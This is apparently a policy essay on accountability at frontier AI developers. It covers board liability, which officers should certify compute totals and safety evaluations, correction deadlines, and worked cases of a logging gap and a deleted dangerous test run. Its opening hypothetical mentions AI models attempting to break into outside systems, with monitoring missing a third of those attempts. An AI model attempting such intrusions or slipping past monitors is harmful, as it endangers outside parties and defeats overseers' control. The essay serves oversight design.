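Suppose an auditor reports to a board committee that the company's monitoring misses a third of its models' attempts to break into outside systems. One director never opens the report. A second asks the chief technology officer about it, hears that engineers will fix the problem by March, and asks nothing further. A third understands the finding but persuades the committee to drop it because a release is due.

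The third director is the most likely to be held liable, because she consciously disregarded a warning. The second probably isn't liable, because Delaware law lets directors rely on officers when it is reasonable to do so, as Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI* notes. The first probably wouldn't be liable for one unread report either, but might be for habitually leaving reports unread. Kupor's claim is therefore too strong for directors who do too little, though it is right about those who knowingly do nothing.

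Even a successful lawsuit may not cost the directors anything. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed stockholders to sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of aircraft safety after two fatal crashes. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. No final Delaware decision has yet applied directors' duty of oversight to failures of AI governance, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*.

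Someone also has to bring the case. Anyone with a few shares in a listed company can try, but a private developer's stockholders are mostly investors and employees who have reasons not to sue. This could change at OpenAI, which the OECD page describes as preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with two state attorneys general also give OpenAI's directors an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. A director who ignored an auditor to protect revenue would breach that duty, but would not necessarily owe stockholders money.

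The accord would mainly provide better evidence of what the committee was told. If auditors send the committee dated reports, its members will find it much harder to say later that nobody told them.

### Who should sign

The signatory can be the chief executive, the chief technology officer, a designated safety officer, or a board committee. The developer can also have two officers each sign for their own subject.

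| Signatory | Knowledge | Authority | Independence | Risk of scapegoating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Mostly summaries | Can stop any release | Low, since a release benefits her | Low |
| Chief technology officer | Good on compute, patchier on safety tests | Can order a recount or change the logs | Low, because she runs the teams involved | Moderate |
| Safety officer | Good on tests, weak on compute | Whatever the company grants her | Good if she doesn't run development | High if she can't delay a release |
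| Separate safety and compute officers | Best | Each controls her own records | Good for safety, weaker for compute | Moderate, since each can blame the other |
| Board committee | Weakest | Can overrule the chief executive but meets rarely | Best | Low, but responsibility is spread thinly |

Having the chief executive certify the reports makes sense if the aim is to get a powerful person's attention. Sarbanes-Oxley and the order against Facebook both require certification by the chief executive. But she has no practical way to judge a utilisation estimate, and she would probably collect sub-certifications from the people who should have signed in the first place.

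It would be a mistake for the committee to sign a report. The committee is useful because it hears complaints about reports and asks their authors awkward questions, and it could not do this well for a report it had signed.

Assigning the duties to separate officers seems best. The chief technology officer would sign for compute, since she can order a recount, and a safety officer who doesn't run model development would sign for tests and safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice supports this division because it separates executives who create a risk from those who monitor it. The chief technology officer isn't independent, so finance staff have to check her compute figure.

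The chief executive should still sign something. Otherwise, she could appoint a weak safety officer and let that officer take the blame. She could sign alongside the specialists, as under New York's cybersecurity rule, and add one sentence to each report: "The officers who signed could have delayed this release, and I overruled neither of them except as stated here." She knows whether this is true without reading any logs. Auditors in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act would look for much the same thing when they assess whether senior staff have real power.

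### Five statements and the people behind them

The table below is a proposal. No law or company uses it as it stands, but nearly every part has a precedent in another industry or in a developer's own policy.

| Statement | Record owner | Independent checker | Signatory | Certificate wording | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total | Infrastructure staff for chip logs, research staff for tokens | Finance for the list of clusters; an engineer outside the count for utilisation | Chief technology officer | "I asked the people who counted what the total leaves out. The report gives their answers, the range and the date." | Within 45 days, or two working days if the new range reaches a legal threshold |
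| Evaluation result | Evaluation staff | Someone outside the team for the scores; an outside evaluator for the method | Safety officer | "These tests ran on the released version. The report lists every planned, discarded and rescored test that the testers told me about." | Two working days if the model looks more dangerous than reported, otherwise 45 days |
| Safeguard effectiveness | Safeguards team | Testers from outside that team | Safety officer | "These people tried to break the safeguard for this long, with these results. I consider it adequate for the reasons given." | Two working days after anyone finds a serious way around it |
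| Incident report | Incident responders | Internal audit, after the first filing | Safety officer or a named deputy | "This is what we knew at this time, and these questions are open." | Whenever an answer changes the report |
| Compliance with the framework | Compliance staff | Internal audit, plus a yearly outside review | Chief executive | "We followed the framework except in the instances listed." | Tell the board at once if safety is affected, and list the breach publicly |

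The wording for compute and evaluations comes from the two environmental certificates, and the safeguard wording follows SB 1047, California's vetoed bill.

The deadlines for corrections also have precedents. Under the federal greenhouse-gas rules, a company has 45 days to submit a revised report after discovering a substantive error. Nuclear license holders have two working days to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about information with significant implications for public safety. Forty-five days allows time for a recount, but is far too long if someone has found a way to get weapons advice from a public model. The developer should send that kind of correction to the regulator privately, since publishing it could teach people the method.

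The best precedent for the compliance statement comes from a developer, Anthropic, which listed several ways it had fallen short of its old policy when it revised that policy in October 2024. For example, a set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The list is still on Anthropic's page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). A compliance statement is easier to believe if it lists small failures like these.

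Anthropic dealt with the late evaluations partly by lengthening the interval between them from three months to six, because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be right, but a company could eliminate any breach by changing the rule it broke. A company should therefore say in its compliance statement whether it changed its behaviour or the rule.

### Nine days missing from the log

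The first case for testing the table is an honest error. Suppose a developer runs 28,000 rented chips for 108 days at 40% of each chip's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chips do about 9.7 × 10²³ operations a day, or 1.05 × 10²⁶ in total. But the logging service fails for nine days and nobody notices, so the engineer's query returns only 99 days of work, or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below the threshold.

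The chief technology officer asks him what the total leaves out. He says "nothing" and believes it, so her question doesn't help here. Such a question helps when somebody knows about a gap, as the engineer in the original compute case did.

The independent checkers do better, finding that the cloud bill is about $12 million higher than the logged chip-hours would cost at $2 each. The engineer reasonably guesses that the chips were idle during repairs, but a checker asks for the training log and finds that the model kept processing tokens throughout the nine days. The engineer corrects the total, and the company learns before release that it is a frontier developer.

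If the checkers also miss the gap and someone finds it a year later, the officer can show what she asked and which records the checkers compared, so she is probably safe under a reasonable-steps standard. The company still has to correct its position quickly and publish the reports it owed, and a regulator can still fine it. The officer should sign the compute total even though the American states don't require the company to report it, because the total is the company's evidence of whether the law applies.

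### A test result that disappears

A deliberate falsehood is much harder to catch. An evaluation team runs 40 tests to see whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. In test 23, the model gives a tester dangerously good advice. The team's manager decides that the prompt was unfair, deletes the run and has another tester repeat it with a weaker prompt. The draft report lists 40 tests and no dangerous answers.

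The colleague who recounts the scores can check only the records that still exist, so they find 40 scores and no dangerous answers and confirm the false result.

The company could catch the deletion if software numbered each run when it started and stored the log where the evaluation team couldn't edit it. The checker would then see 41 runs for 40 tests and ask about the extra one. Anthropic plans to do something similar once AI can automate much of AI research. It would keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. A company has no obvious reason to wait until then to protect its test logs.

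Without such a log, an outside evaluator has a modest chance of finding the problem. An evaluator who repeats ten of the 40 tests at random has a 25% chance of including test 23. If the model gives the dangerous answer in 60% of attempts, running each of the ten tests once would reveal it only 15% of the time. The evaluator could improve these odds by concentrating on the tests where a bad result would matter most and running each several times. OpenAI has said it will let outside organisations assess its models' capabilities, safeguards and safety cases, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. It would help if those evaluators also chose some of the tests.

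The first tester, though, already knows what happened. The safety officer's certificate commits her to asking the testers and not just their manager, so she will ask this tester directly about discarded runs. If the tester answers truthfully, the officer can stop the report. If everyone on the team lies to her, she will probably sign a false statement without being at fault. If she ordered the deletion herself, her signature is worthless, and the tester has to find someone else to tell.

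### Getting a disagreement past the manager

Two procedures would help the tester, one for disagreements that people are willing to put their names to and one for those they aren't.

The NRC has a good model for the first. Its staff can refuse to concur with a draft document and write down why, and the manager responsible must respond before signing it. A developer could add a space for disagreement to each of the five statements. Nobody could edit or shorten an entry, and the signing officer would have to answer it in writing. If the officer and the entry's writer still disagreed about something important, both texts would go to the board committee. Adding the space would take almost no work, and the engineer in the original compute case could have put their note there.

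Officers will stop reading the entries if every engineer objects to every paragraph, so it seems reasonable to require a written answer only when an objection, if correct, would change a figure, a conclusion or a release decision.

Anthropic lets staff who fear their manager report anonymously, investigates the reports and updates the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Since early 2026, according to Anthropic, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the policy. This helps the tester, who may be unsure whether deleting an unfair run is allowed. But if only two people ran test 23, the manager will have a good idea who filed an anonymous report, so the company also needs to keep the manager out of decisions about the tester's pay and promotion while it investigates.

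Anthropic also shows its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Some of them will know enough to spot a claim that doesn't match their own work, so a manager who wants to hide a result has to consider that one of the readers may have run the test.

### Cost and delay

The checking is fairly cheap by AI developers' standards. If the five statements take 60 working days of staff time per model, at $2,000 a day, they cost $120,000, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly $145 million for the chips in the logging example. By comparison, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead.

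Delay could cost far more. If a model would bring in $10 million a day, a week's delay would cost $70 million. OpenAI says openly that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and in August it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Outside evaluations may take weeks or months, Punto Informatico notes, and a competitor may release its own model in the meantime.

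Most of the waiting can be avoided if finance staff compare bills with logs every month during training and testers record discarded runs as they go. By the release date, the officers should have only the last few weeks to check. A minor disagreement can go into the report without delaying the release. An officer should use the authority to delay a release only when an unresolved problem could change a safety conclusion or a legal duty.

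A company can also save time by fixing the date to which a report applies. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, which avoids rewriting them for every late change. That gap is acceptable for a general account of risk but too long for a compute total or a test result, because a month of further training could change either, and the officer should sign for the version that customers will get.

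For incident reports, by contrast, the independent check can come after the signature, because a missing signature could make the company miss a 72-hour deadline. The named deputy should be able to sign at any hour, even with many questions still unanswered.

Small developers have more reason than large ones to object to the table, because a company with 30 employees can't staff a separate audit department. It could have the infrastructure and evaluation teams check each other's records and pay an outsider for a few days' work before each release. The teams would know each other well, so the outsider should choose which records to review.
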